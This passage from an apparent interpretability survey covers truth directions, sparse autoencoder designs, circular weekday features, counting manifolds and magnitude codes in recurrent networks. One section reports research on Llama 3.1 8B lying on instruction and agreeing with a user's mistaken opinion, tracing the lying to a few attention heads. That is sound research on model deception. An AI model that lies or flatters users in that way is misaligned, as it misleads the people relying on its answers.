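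Nobody seems to have run that test on these conversations, but some existing evidence favours the role-playing explanation. Lampinen and colleagues used a dialogue, written by a large language model, in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The margin swung back and forth as the model took each side. In another test, they extended the chakras conversation with a request to review it, followed by a reply that criticised the earlier answers. The margin moved much of the way back but did not become clearly positive. Such quick changes are hard to explain by a lasting change in the model's knowledge, and Lampinen and colleagues also lean towards role-playing.

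In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama 3.1 8B either to answer honestly or to lie about simple facts, and computed the direction from false to true at each layer under each instruction. The two directions were nearly parallel up to the middle layers. In later layers they diverged until they were almost opposite, although a classifier could still separate true from false under both instructions. So when this model lies on request, it seems to first represent the fact in the usual way and then reverse it. The same change appeared when the model had to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and when it had to report left and right from another person's viewpoint, which involves no falsehood.

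A few attention heads in the middle layers had a large effect on the lying. When Yang and colleagues copied the activity of the most important heads from lying runs into honest runs, the model's answers shifted towards false ones and the truth direction also turned. Copying randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The researchers take this as evidence that the turn and the lying have a common cause, not as proof that the turn produces the lie.

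In Gemma, by contrast, Lampinen and colleagues found the reversal from the earliest layers in which their probe could read factuality, and it persisted through the later ones. This weakens the comparison with instructed lying and makes it more plausible that what the model represents really changes. But the two studies used different models, and Lampinen and colleagues read the activations after the answer had appeared in the text, when any reversal may already have been complete.

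Truth directions can also fail in long conversations without changing meaning. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie came earlier. Adding the same key phrase to the end of every conversation improved the results considerably, so part of the difficulty was probably the position at which the probe took its reading. Position can't explain the reversals in Gemma, because the question and answer being tested always came last.

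Measuring the margin after the answer also limits what it can show about whether the model uses the direction, since changing activations at that point cannot change the answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted another direction at the token before the answer, to predict whether the correct answer was "Yes". Pushing the activations along it made Gemma more likely to say "Yes" when there was no earlier conversation. The same push made "No" more likely on questions about chakras after the chakras conversation, but after the consciousness conversation it had much the same effect as with no earlier conversation. A steering vector that has the intended effect in one long conversation may therefore have the opposite effect in another.

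## Sparse feature dictionaries and signed features

To train a truth probe, a researcher has to choose the concept, label examples and guess which contexts might matter. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires none of these steps and learns thousands of latents at once, each with its own direction, from unlabelled activations. But in most SAEs a latent's activation cannot fall below zero, which makes it awkward to represent a concept with two opposite ends, such as true and false.

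### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a unit

An SAE processes an activation vector h in three steps:

1. The encoder computes a weighted sum for each latent, u = W·h + c.
2. A threshold turns most of these sums into zeros. What remains are the activations z.
3. The decoder adds up the latents' directions, each scaled by its activation: h′ = b + z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + …

In the classic design, the threshold is a ReLU and training minimises

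loss = |h − h′|² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second favours solutions with few active latents. The second term also makes activations too small. If a latent with a direction of length 1 should be 1, the loss is lowest when it is 1 − λ/2, which is 0.9 for λ = 0.2. Later designs avoid this shrinkage. For example, a TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest sums, while a gated SAE computes whether a latent is active separately from how active it is.

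A suitable SAE can separate the two features mixed in each unit of the two-unit example, where A = 2·French + question and B = −French + question. Its French latent has the decoder direction (2, −1) and the encoder reading vector (1/3, −1/3). Its question latent has the decoder direction (1, 1) and the reading vector (1/3, 2/3). For a French question, A is 3 and B is 0. The encoder gives both latents a value of 1, and the decoder returns (2, −1) + (1, 1) = (3, 0). B's value of 0 is the sum of −1 from the French latent and +1 from the question latent.

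In general, an SAE describes unit i as

hᵢ ≈ bᵢ + z₁·d₁ᵢ + z₂·d₂ᵢ + …

Latent activations must be zero or positive, but the decoder weights d₁ᵢ, d₂ᵢ and so on can have either sign, so an active latent can raise or lower a unit's value.

Sparse feature dictionaries apply the additivity claim to a very long list of features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 32 latents for each dimension of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, or 73,728 in total. Even with this many latents, the description can fail on a new input, because only 80 to 320 of them were active at a time and their directions stay fixed.

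### One latent or two for a signed axis

Suppose a model represents sentiment on a single line, with the direction d = (0.6, −0.8) and a value s that is positive for praise and negative for complaint:

| Sentiment s | Activation vector | Latent along d | Latent along −d | One signed latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1.2, −1.6) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

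A non-negative dictionary uses two latents for this axis, while a signed one uses a single latent. Both reconstruct every vector exactly with at most one latent active, so the non-negative version is wider but equally sparse. A non-negative dictionary could also use a single latent by setting b to −2d and the activation to s + 2, but that latent would be active on nearly every input, which sparse dictionaries are designed to avoid.

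Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that the restriction to non-negative activations breaks such concepts into redundant pieces. They derive the usual thresholds from one step of a standard algorithm for sparse coding, and show that each follows from a sparsity penalty plus a separate condition that activations are not negative. Dropping the condition from the TopK version gives their AbsTopK threshold, which keeps the k sums that are furthest from zero and preserves their signs. With k = 2, for instance:

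| Encoder sums | 3 | 0.4 | −2.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AbsTopK | 3 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |

Zhu and colleagues trained both kinds of SAE, along with a third that uses a fixed threshold, on four language models. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most levels of sparsity. They also used the latents to steer two of the models towards safer answers. The table shows scores on HarmBench, where higher means safer here, followed by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

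| Model and layer | Unsteered | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, 18 | 17.0, 77.3 | 78.2, 75.2 | 81.3, 75.9 | 80.6, 75.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, 20 | 17.0, 77.3 | 77.0, 75.0 | 79.0, 76.4 | 80.0, 76.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | 19.0, 52.2 | 69.8, 49.1 | 70.2, 51.3 | 70.8, 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16 | 19.0, 52.2 | 70.2, 48.5 | 71.7, 51.0 | 72.0, 50.8 |

AbsTopK beat TopK on both the safety and general knowledge tests in all four rows, by up to 3.1 points. It performed about as well as the difference in means, which requires labelled examples. It scored slightly lower on safety in three of the four rows, and the same or slightly higher on general knowledge.

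Lower error at the same width would not be surprising, since a signed dictionary can use every direction both ways. The surprise is that AbsTopK does not always achieve it. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the two thresholds with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active, and otherwise identical training. They used activations from the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2, as well as artificial data:

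| Data | TopK error | AbsTopK error |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.166 | 0.177 |
| DINOv2 | 0.217 | 0.235 |
| Artificial, evenly spread directions | 0.447 | 0.318 |
| Artificial, clustered directions | 0.357 | 0.303 |

On the real activations, AbsTopK's error was 7 to 8% higher. Nelson and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Zhu and colleagues' because of differences in training. The two studies also got different results on a test that removes a misleading cue from a probe by setting latents to zero. Zhu and colleagues reported an especially clear advantage for AbsTopK on this test, but Nelson and colleagues found that AbsTopK scored 0.330 on Pythia-160M and TopK scored 0.381. They point out that the test may favour non-negative latents, because zero clearly means absence in such latents.

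AbsTopK did better on the artificial data, but those data suit it because every feature was a signed axis, with a random value that was equally likely to be positive or negative when the feature was active. The reversal on real activations would make sense if most features there are simply present or absent, but it is weak evidence for that because the result seems to depend so much on training.

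### A signed latent with learned thresholds

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) kept signed activations but replaced the fixed number of active latents with learned thresholds. Each latent projects the input onto its own decoder direction. The latent is positive if the rescaled projection is above an upper threshold, negative if it is below a lower one, and exactly zero in between. A separate calculation sets the size of the activation, so the sparsity penalty does not shrink it.

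They tested the design on the outputs of an MLP layer and an attention layer and on the residual stream, in Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. These are results for the MLP output in Pythia-1B, where each dictionary had 32,768 latents and about 64 were active. Dead latents are those that almost never activate:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gated, non-negative | 71.1% | 73.7% |
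| AbsTopK | 66.6% | 0.0% |
| Sign-aware gated | 74.1% | 0.8% |

AbsTopK again reconstructed worse than a non-negative dictionary, while the other signed design reconstructed better. But these dictionaries differ in more than their signs, and AbsTopK also has a different kind of encoder.

Wieciech and colleagues mainly claim that a sign-aware dictionary can do the same job with half the latents. Across the six combinations of model and site, the half-width version explained between 0.8 percentage points less and 2.2 points more of the variance than a full-width gated SAE. But most of the gated SAE's latents were dead. At the MLP output in Pythia-1B, about 8,600 of its 32,768 latents were working, fewer than in the half-width dictionary, where nearly all 16,384 were. When both had 16,384 latents, signs improved the reconstruction of MLP outputs by 1.3 to 1.7 points, made little difference in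 the residual stream and slightly worsened the reconstruction of attention outputs.

### Opposites and unrelated pairs

Better reconstruction would not show that the two sides of a latent have opposite meanings. In toy networks, two unrelated features often form an antipodal pair, so that the value along their shared line is f₁ − f₂. A signed dictionary represents the pair with one latent, which might be positive for animal faces and negative for cars, while a non-negative dictionary gives each feature its own latent. Splitting the line into two latents, which Zhu and colleagues regard as a defect, is the right description here, and the signed latent is polysemantic in the same way as the units that the dictionary was supposed to explain. For sentiment, the single signed latent is the right description and the split is a defect. Both dictionaries reconstruct both cases perfectly, so reconstruction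 error cannot be used to distinguish the two cases.

SAE training also treats opposites in meaning like any other features that point in opposite directions, because the error from representing two features with one line depends only on the angle between them. Wieciech and colleagues consider two features that never occur together, with directions of length 1 and a cosine of c between them. The best single line for both loses (1 + c)/2 of their squared length, which is nothing for an exact antipodal pair (c = −1), 10% for c = −0.8, and half for a pair at right angles.

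Zhu and colleagues illustrate their argument with a latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences, which shows that such latents exist. To find out how common they are, Wieciech and colleagues sampled 150 latents from their half-width dictionaries that were active in both directions. Two language models described each side from example texts, without being told which latent the texts came from, and then classified how the sides were related. Both models labeled the sides as opposites for only 2 of 135 latents (1.5%), and the estimated share with unrelated sides was 64%. When the researchers paired sides from different latents at random, 65% of the pairs were unrelated. The result was no better for AbsTopK latents, 59% of which had unrelated sides.

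The 1.5% is probably too low. Only 36% of the latents had two sides that both judges could even partly interpret. And when the researchers split the examples from a single side into two sets, the judges recognised the two sets as related only 75% of the time. But these problems also affected the random pairs, and the real latents were not opposed significantly more often than the random pairs were.

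The audit also included pairs of latents with nearly opposite directions from an ordinary gated SAE. In 63% of these pairs, the two latents were unrelated, whereas they should have been two halves of the same concept if non-negative dictionaries mainly split signed concepts in half.

Wieciech and colleagues then set each latent to a strongly positive and a strongly negative value and compared the effects on next-token predictions across the whole vocabulary. Their score is 1 when these effects are exact opposites and 0 when they are uncorrelated. Signed latents averaged 0.83, so the two values had largely opposite effects. Random directions scored below zero because pushing either way harmed the predictions similarly.

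An unrelated pair of features could also produce a high score, because the texts in this experiment already activated the latent. If a text contains the first feature, a positive push strengthens that feature, while a negative push removes it and then adds the second. The two resulting changes in the prediction have a correlation of about −0.71, which is a score of 0.71, if the features affect different words equally strongly and the researchers measured both changes from the unedited prediction. So a score of 0.83 is compatible with one scale but does not rule out two unrelated features on one line.

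A better test would move the latent gradually through zero and measure the effects associated with each end separately. If the latent represents a sentiment scale, words of praise should keep becoming less likely as its value falls from 2 through 0 to −2. If it combines animal faces and cars, and later layers process each through something like a ReLU, the effects of "animal face" should stop changing at zero, and the effects of "car" should begin there. The starting inputs should contain neither feature.

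Inputs that contain both features would provide a second check. A review with equal amounts of praise and complaint belongs in the middle of the sentiment scale, so a value near zero suits it. A picture of a dog beside a car would also give a value near zero, even though dogs and cars are not opposite ends of a scale. If the model represents the two features only along the latent's line, it should respond to the picture as if both were missing. Together with blinded labels for the two sides, these tests would show whether one signed label or two separate labels describe the latent better.

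### The part of the activation that a dictionary misses

No practical dictionary reconstructs activations perfectly, with or without signs. Researchers call the remaining error dark matter. It could be evidence against linear features if it consisted of things that a sum of directions cannot express, but *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation vector can predict a large part of the error vector. The error's length is also linearly predictable, and small and large SAEs tend to reconstruct the same tokens badly.

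Some ordinary failures would produce a linearly predictable error. If the dictionary lacks a feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others, the error is the projection of h onto that direction. If shrinkage makes every activation 10% too small, the error is 0.1·h (ignoring the constant b). In both examples the features are linear, and the error comes from the dictionary's size or its training.

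*Decomposing The Dark Matter* divides the error into absent features, linear error and nonlinear error. The nonlinear error is the most plausible place to look for features that need more than one direction, such as circular ones. But nonlinear error can also come from the encoder, which has to pick the right latents in a single step.

Nelson and colleagues provide evidence that the encoder causes some of the error. They replaced the usual encoder with one that revises its estimate over five steps. With the same numbers of latents and active latents, the error fell from 0.179 to 0.148 in Pythia-160M and from 0.237 to 0.191 in DINOv2. The decoder was still a weighted sum of directions, so at least a sixth of the earlier error in each model was not due to the limits of linear description.

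SAEs can leave a large reconstruction error even when every feature is linear. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial 100-dimensional vectors, each the sum of about 20 of 3,200 random directions with positive weights. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these vectors, with 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in real text, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. The remaining 29% can't be evidence against linearity, because the data contained only linear features.

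The 71% was also a poor indicator of whether the SAEs had found the right directions. Three SAEs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all among the most common, and TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. BatchTopK, which limits the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs instead of for each input, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features but explained about two thirds of the variance. An SAE's failure to recover most features in data like these is stronger evidence about the training method than about the features.

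### Splitting and absorption

An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly and still divide features differently from the network. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general latent with several narrower ones, such as separate latents for dogs, cats and horses instead of one for animals. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but stops responding when a more specific latent is active.

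A small example shows why training rewards absorption. Suppose a layer represents "animal" along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0, 1). Every dog is an animal, so a text about a dog gives (1, 1). One dictionary has a latent for each feature. The other has an "animal" latent along (1, 0) and a "dog" latent along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71):

| Text | Activation vector | Faithful: animal, dog | Absorbing: "animal", dog |
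|---|---|---|---|
| No animal | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Dog | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct all three vectors exactly. For the dog text, the absorbing dictionary has one active latent instead of two, and its activations sum to 1.41 instead of 2, so it has the lower loss. An ordinary encoder can produce these values. The "animal" latent only has to compute ReLU(h₁ − h₂), which is 1 for the cat and 0 for the dog.

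The result is a latent that means "animals other than dogs". Its strongest examples would all be animals, so a researcher who labelled it from those examples would probably call it "animal" and not notice that it excludes dogs. Anyone who then used the latent to detect animals would miss the dogs.

This is all consistent with linear features. The activation vectors in the example are exact sums of two directions, and a probe that checks whether h₁ is above 0.5 detects every animal. The problem arises because a sparsity penalty favours the description with the least activity, which need not be the one the network uses when one feature implies another. Signed activations don't help here because the example has no opposite features to merge. Wieciech and colleagues say that their method does not address absorption.

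### Different dictionaries from different seeds

If SAEs recovered a network's features, two training runs on the same data should yield the same ones. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs that differed only in their random seeds, then matched each latent in one run to its closest counterpart in another. For TopK on Pythia-160M, the matched directions had an average cosine of 0.81. The activations agreed less well, with only about 23 of the 40 latents active on a typical token in one run having a match that was active in the other. With AbsTopK, the average cosine was 0.87 and about 31 latents had an active match, so the signed dictionary was more reproducible even though it reconstructed less accurately. The gains were much smaller on DINOv2.

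A large dictionary offers several ways to write the same vector. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the vector (2, 1) is twice the first plus the second. It is also the first plus 1.41 times the third. Both versions are exact and use two latents. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can be equally accurate and equally sparse but activate different latents on the same inputs. Two runs could therefore learn the same directions but identify different features in the same text.

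Instability alone is not evidence against linear features, because it also appears when the features are linear by construction. On the evenly spread artificial data, the average cosine between matched directions was only 0.61 for TopK. Better training was enough to fix this on that data. A signed SAE with the five-step encoder and a penalty on overlap between latents that are active together reached 0.999, with almost no error.

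On real activations from Pythia-160M, the same improved SAE had the lowest error of any that Nelson and colleagues tried, but it was slightly less stable than ordinary TopK, with an average cosine of 0.80. They attribute the instability to the difficulty of optimising this SAE. Another possibility is that some features lie on curved surfaces, which an SAE has to cover with flat patches, and each run might arrange the patches differently. Stability results alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

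TopK performed poorly on the artificial data of Nelson and colleagues but recovered features almost perfectly in one experiment by Korznikov and colleagues. The two datasets differed in several ways, most notably that features took both positive and negative values in the first and only positive values in the second. A non-negative dictionary seems to work well when features are non-negative, which is another reason to find out whether a network's features take negative values before choosing a dictionary.

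### Scores from nearly random dictionaries

Without a list of true features, researchers usually judge an SAE by its scores on standard tests. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether these scores depend on learning the right directions. They trained three versions of SAEs, each normally except for one restriction. The first version kept the decoder directions fixed at their random starting values, and the second did the same with the encoder directions. In the third, each decoder direction could move only while its cosine with its starting value was at least 0.8.

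The third version came close to ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the unrestricted version. When a language model labeled each latent and used the label to predict which texts would activate that latent, accuracy was 88%, compared with 90%. In a test of editing facts, such as changing the country that Paris is in without changing the language spoken there, the third version scored 0.73 and the ordinary SAE scored 0.72.

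However, calling these directions "nearly random" overstates their randomness. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any feature at right angles to that starting value. Among 73,728 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the closest to a given feature would typically have a cosine of only about 0.1. The restricted decoder could therefore still learn a lot, and its encoder was unrestricted.

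The fully random versions are a stricter comparison, and they did noticeably worse on most tests. With a random decoder or a random encoder, the SAE explained about 60% of the variance, and the editing scores were roughly 0.6. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents had labels that were more than 70% accurate.

SAEs with a random encoder or decoder did nearly as well as ordinary SAEs on one test. The test chooses the single latent that best separates two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately that latent classifies new examples. With 225 latents active at a time, accuracy was 70% for the ordinary SAE, 70% with a random decoder and 65% with a random encoder, where guessing would give 50%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the similar scores to the size of the dictionary, since some of 73,728 latents will match almost any concept by chance.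 The random decoder's score also has a simpler explanation. The test uses only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder, and that encoder was trained.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. We can conclude even less from them about linear features. A random dictionary can score well whether or not the network stores its features as directions, so a trained dictionary's scores are evidence about those features only to the extent that they exceed a random dictionary's scores.

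## Features that need more than one direction

A latent in a sparse dictionary has a fixed direction and one number for its activation. This format suits a feature with one degree of freedom, such as how positive a review is, but it suits the day of the week less well because the days form a cycle. It fails if a network uses the size of an activation to encode something other than the feature's strength. Researchers have raised both cases as objections to the linear representation hypothesis, but the two depart from linearity by very different amounts.

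### A week in two units

Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day d on a circle at the angle θ = d·360°/7. Suppose that unit 1 equals cos θ and unit 2 equals sin θ. The last two columns of the table are weighted sums of the units, one along the direction (0.97, 0.22) and one along Wednesday's own direction, (−0.22, 0.97):

| Day | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Along (0.97, 0.22) | Along Wednesday |
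|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | −0.22 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 | −0.78 | 0.62 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.22 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 | −0.43 | −0.90 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 | 0.43 | −0.90 |

Each unit is positive for some days and negative for others. Unit 1 has the same value for Tuesday and Sunday. The direction (0.97, 0.22) gives every day a different value, but in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday, so moving activations along it would not take them through the days in calendar order. If the circle represented a continuous quantity, every value between the two extremes of any direction would correspond to two points on the circle, so no single direction could recover the quantity.

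If the seven days are spaced evenly around a unit circle in a plane, a cut-off of 0.8 along Wednesday's direction detects Wednesday, and the same test works for each other day along its own direction. Projecting onto all seven directions and choosing the largest value gives the day. The plane also simplifies some calculations. For example, "two days later" is a rotation by about 103 degrees, which one fixed matrix can perform for any starting day. If the number of days also varies, the network has to combine its angle φ with the starting day's angle θ by computing cos(θ + φ) = cos θ·cos φ − sin θ·sin φ. This formula contains interactions, because each term multiplies a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other.

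The same activations could also come from seven one-dimensional features, one for each day, that never occur together and share two dimensions as the five features in the pentagon do. A circle of points is therefore not enough to show that a network has a two-dimensional feature.

### Circles in language models

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of features that need several dimensions. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude are independent parts, and separate directions for each breed of dog are parts that never occur together. A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible.

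Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so the researchers used two scores. The first is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, which is zero if some rotation makes them independent. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. If two features never occur together and each has its own axis, a band along the axis of the more common feature contains at least half of the points. If the seven days of the week are equally common and lie on a circle, a narrow band contains at most two of them, or 29% of the points. The days therefore look irreducible by the second score even if they are seven separate features that share a plane.

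Engels and colleagues looked for candidates by grouping sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, three of the 1,000 groups formed circles, one for the days of the week, one for the months of the year and one for the years of the twentieth century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, on a combination of the two scores. The researchers also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

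They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months, and Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give.

In Llama and Mistral, the intervention had three steps:

1. Fit a linear map from the activations at the day's token to points on a circle.
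2. Replace the model's point with the point for another day.
3. Set everything outside this plane to its average over all the prompts.

In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as copying the layer's entire activation vector from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than copying the five directions with the most variance. The plane therefore passes the test for use. In Mistral, the top answer for points inside and outside the circle depended on their angle, as expected if the representation is circular.

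Sparse autoencoder latents also gave a usable plane without labels for the days. At layer 8 of Mistral, an intervention in that plane put the new answer's logit ahead of the original answer's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the activations. But at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane gave a lead of 2.32, while the plane fitted to layer 8's activations had no effect. A plane that spans several latents can thus be more robust than one fitted to a small set of prompts.

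These interventions show that the models read the day from the plane, but not that they add days by rotating points in it. Later work on Llama by Feucht and colleagues found that a model can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without using the circle for the calculation. The top answer is always one of seven days, so it would change in steps even if the model represented every point between the days.

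### A ring or seven spokes

Engels and colleagues found some evidence for a continuous ring. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but found them small. With clock times, the activation turned by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

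Time of day had its own single direction, almost perpendicular to the plane of the weekday circle. Gupta and colleagues measured the hour the model predicted after prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway around the circle to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02. A change of the same size along the part of the early-to-late difference outside that plane made the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on which way the activation moved.

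The researchers also fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved the model's activations along it at a constant speed. When they did this at layer 2, later activations and predictions changed little near each day and quickly between days. The model was less sensitive to small changes in seven regions, one per day, which extended outwards from the ring like spokes. Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier found smooth changes in behaviour, but they intervened near the end of the network. Intervening at layer 2 on their prompts again produced steps. Changes near the output pass almost directly into the logits, so smooth behaviour there is weak evidence of how earlier layers process the points between days.

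Activations also stayed close to one of the two days' spokes, rather than falling between them, when the day was uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". When the two days were equally likely, the activations' average distance from the centre was 21 to 27% smaller than when the day was certain, but their angle from the nearest spoke hardly changed. An average over all such sentences could have fallen between the two days and falsely suggested a ring.

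Gupta and colleagues looked at almost 33,000 excerpts of web text that ended in the name of a day. Each day's activations were widely scattered in the plane. For each excerpt, the researchers then replaced the final word with each of the other six days and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. This reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, removing about 87% of the squared scatter. The preceding text therefore mostly shifted all seven days equally, which means that the effects of the context and the day approximately add.

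Together, these results suggest that the week can be described as seven directions in a plane, with the size along each direction showing how definite the day is. A list of seven one-dimensional features can express that, but it leaves out the order of the days, which determines how their directions overlap. In experiments by Prieto and colleagues, correlated features formed a circular arrangement without any underlying continuous variable.

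The evidence for separate states also has limits. Removing the logits for weekday names reduced but did not eliminate the sevenfold pattern in sensitivity. Researchers don't fully understand why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others. The days of the week are also discrete, so a quantity with many intermediate values could behave differently.

### Counting along a curve

The length of a line of text is one feature that needs more than one direction. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters are in the line, although it receives tokens of different lengths. The researchers found that it represents this count along curves that span a few dimensions. A curve like this, or a surface with the same role, is called a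 manifold.

A straight line could also store a count, and a small example shows what a curve adds. If a unit equals the count x, no single cut-off can pick out x = 2 from 1, 2 and 3, because 2 lies between the others. Now place x at the point (x, x²). The weighted sum 4x − x² gives:

| Count x | Point (x, x²) | 4x − x² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 |
| 2 | (2, 4) | 4 |
| 3 | (3, 9) | 3 |

If a network represents each count x as the point (x, x²), the counts lie on a curve in a plane. The weighted sum 4x − x² is 4 when the count is 2 and at most 3 for any other count, so a cut-off of 3.5 detects a count of exactly 2. More generally, 2c·x − x² is highest when x equals c, so every count has its own direction in the plane. Units that start with a weighted sum can therefore use the curve to detect particular counts.

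The detector's response rises and then falls as the count increases, so a researcher looking for a linear trend could miss its connection to the count. Gurnee and colleagues found families of sparse features that divide the curve into stretches, and compared them to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports similar hill-shaped responses in openly available models. Automatically generated labels for these features often missed their role in counting.

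A family of latents can describe the curve piece by piece, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues note for features with complicated geometry in general. But each latent's label covers only its own stretch of the curve, and the count depends on how the pieces fit together. According to Gurnee and colleagues, attention heads "twist" the curves as part of the calculation. This twist is still linear, since a single matrix can turn a whole curve at once, but describing it in terms of separate latents would take a long list of connections.

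The count needs two or more dimensions, but it still occupies a small linear subspace, and linear operations can read and transform it. The count therefore departs from the hypothesis in the number of dimensions per feature. This departure is larger than for the days of the week if every point along the curve stands for a meaningful count. That assumption failed for the weekday ring, and Gupta and colleagues recommend testing it separately for each proposed manifold.

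### Storing order by size

A more serious departure appears in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep what they need in a single state vector. Suppose that such a network stores two items. Token A has the direction (1, 0), token B has the direction (0, 1), and the network adds the first item at scale 1 and the second at scale 0.4:

| Sequence | State (h₁, h₂) | h₁ − h₂ |
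|---|---|---|
| B, B | (0, 1.4) | −1.4 |
| B, A | (0.4, 1) | −0.6 |
| A, B | (1, 0.4) | 0.6 |
| A, A | (1.4, 0) | 1.4 |

The state is an exact sum, so it passes the additivity test. The first item is easy to read, because it is A whenever h₁ − h₂ is positive. But the second item goes B, A, B, A down the table, and all four states lie on one straight line, so no linear classifier can recover it. If the four sequences are equally common, the best linear estimate explains 86% of the variance in the first item and only 14% in the second.

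A network can recover the second item by identifying the first and subtracting it. The sequence A, B gives (1, 0.4), and the larger value shows that the first item is A. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.4), so the second item is B. The method extends to longer sequences if each scale is 0.4 times the previous one, because the scales of the later items then add up to less than the scale of the current one.

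The same direction also has different effects at different strengths. Starting from B, B, adding 0.4·(1, −1) changes the second item and gives B, A, while adding 1·(1, −1) changes the first and gives A, B. In a steering experiment that varied only the strength, the second item would seem to switch back and forth.

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found this kind of code in small gated recurrent networks. They trained the networks to read up to nine random tokens, chosen from 30 symbols, and then repeat them. The smallest networks repeated at least 95% of sequences perfectly.

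The researchers first looked for a separate linear subspace for each position. They learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They then replaced the coordinates for some positions with those from another sequence and checked whether the network produced the intended mixture. A second version looked for subspaces that stored pairs of neighbouring tokens. For the magnitude-based version, they learned a vector for each token and a scale for each position. To replace a token, they added the difference between the new and old vectors at the appropriate scale. The table shows how often each intervention succeeded, in percent:

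| Units in the state | Linear, single tokens | Linear, pairs | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The linear test for single tokens was stricter than the others because it changed about half of the positions at once. But the linear test for pairs also failed in the two smallest networks, even though it changed one token at a time, like the magnitude test. When the researchers fixed two of the scaling parameters, the intervention could not learn the decay from one position to the next, and its success rate at 64 units fell from 87% to 21%.

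The linear search could work in a network of this size. Csordás and colleagues trained other 64-unit networks that did not receive their own previous outputs while repeating the sequence. These networks therefore could not use those outputs to remove one item at a time, and the intervention for pairs succeeded in them 95% of the time. In the original 64-unit networks, a linear probe recovered only 1% of whole sequences, a small nonlinear probe recovered 4%, and a probe that removed the items one by one recovered 97%.

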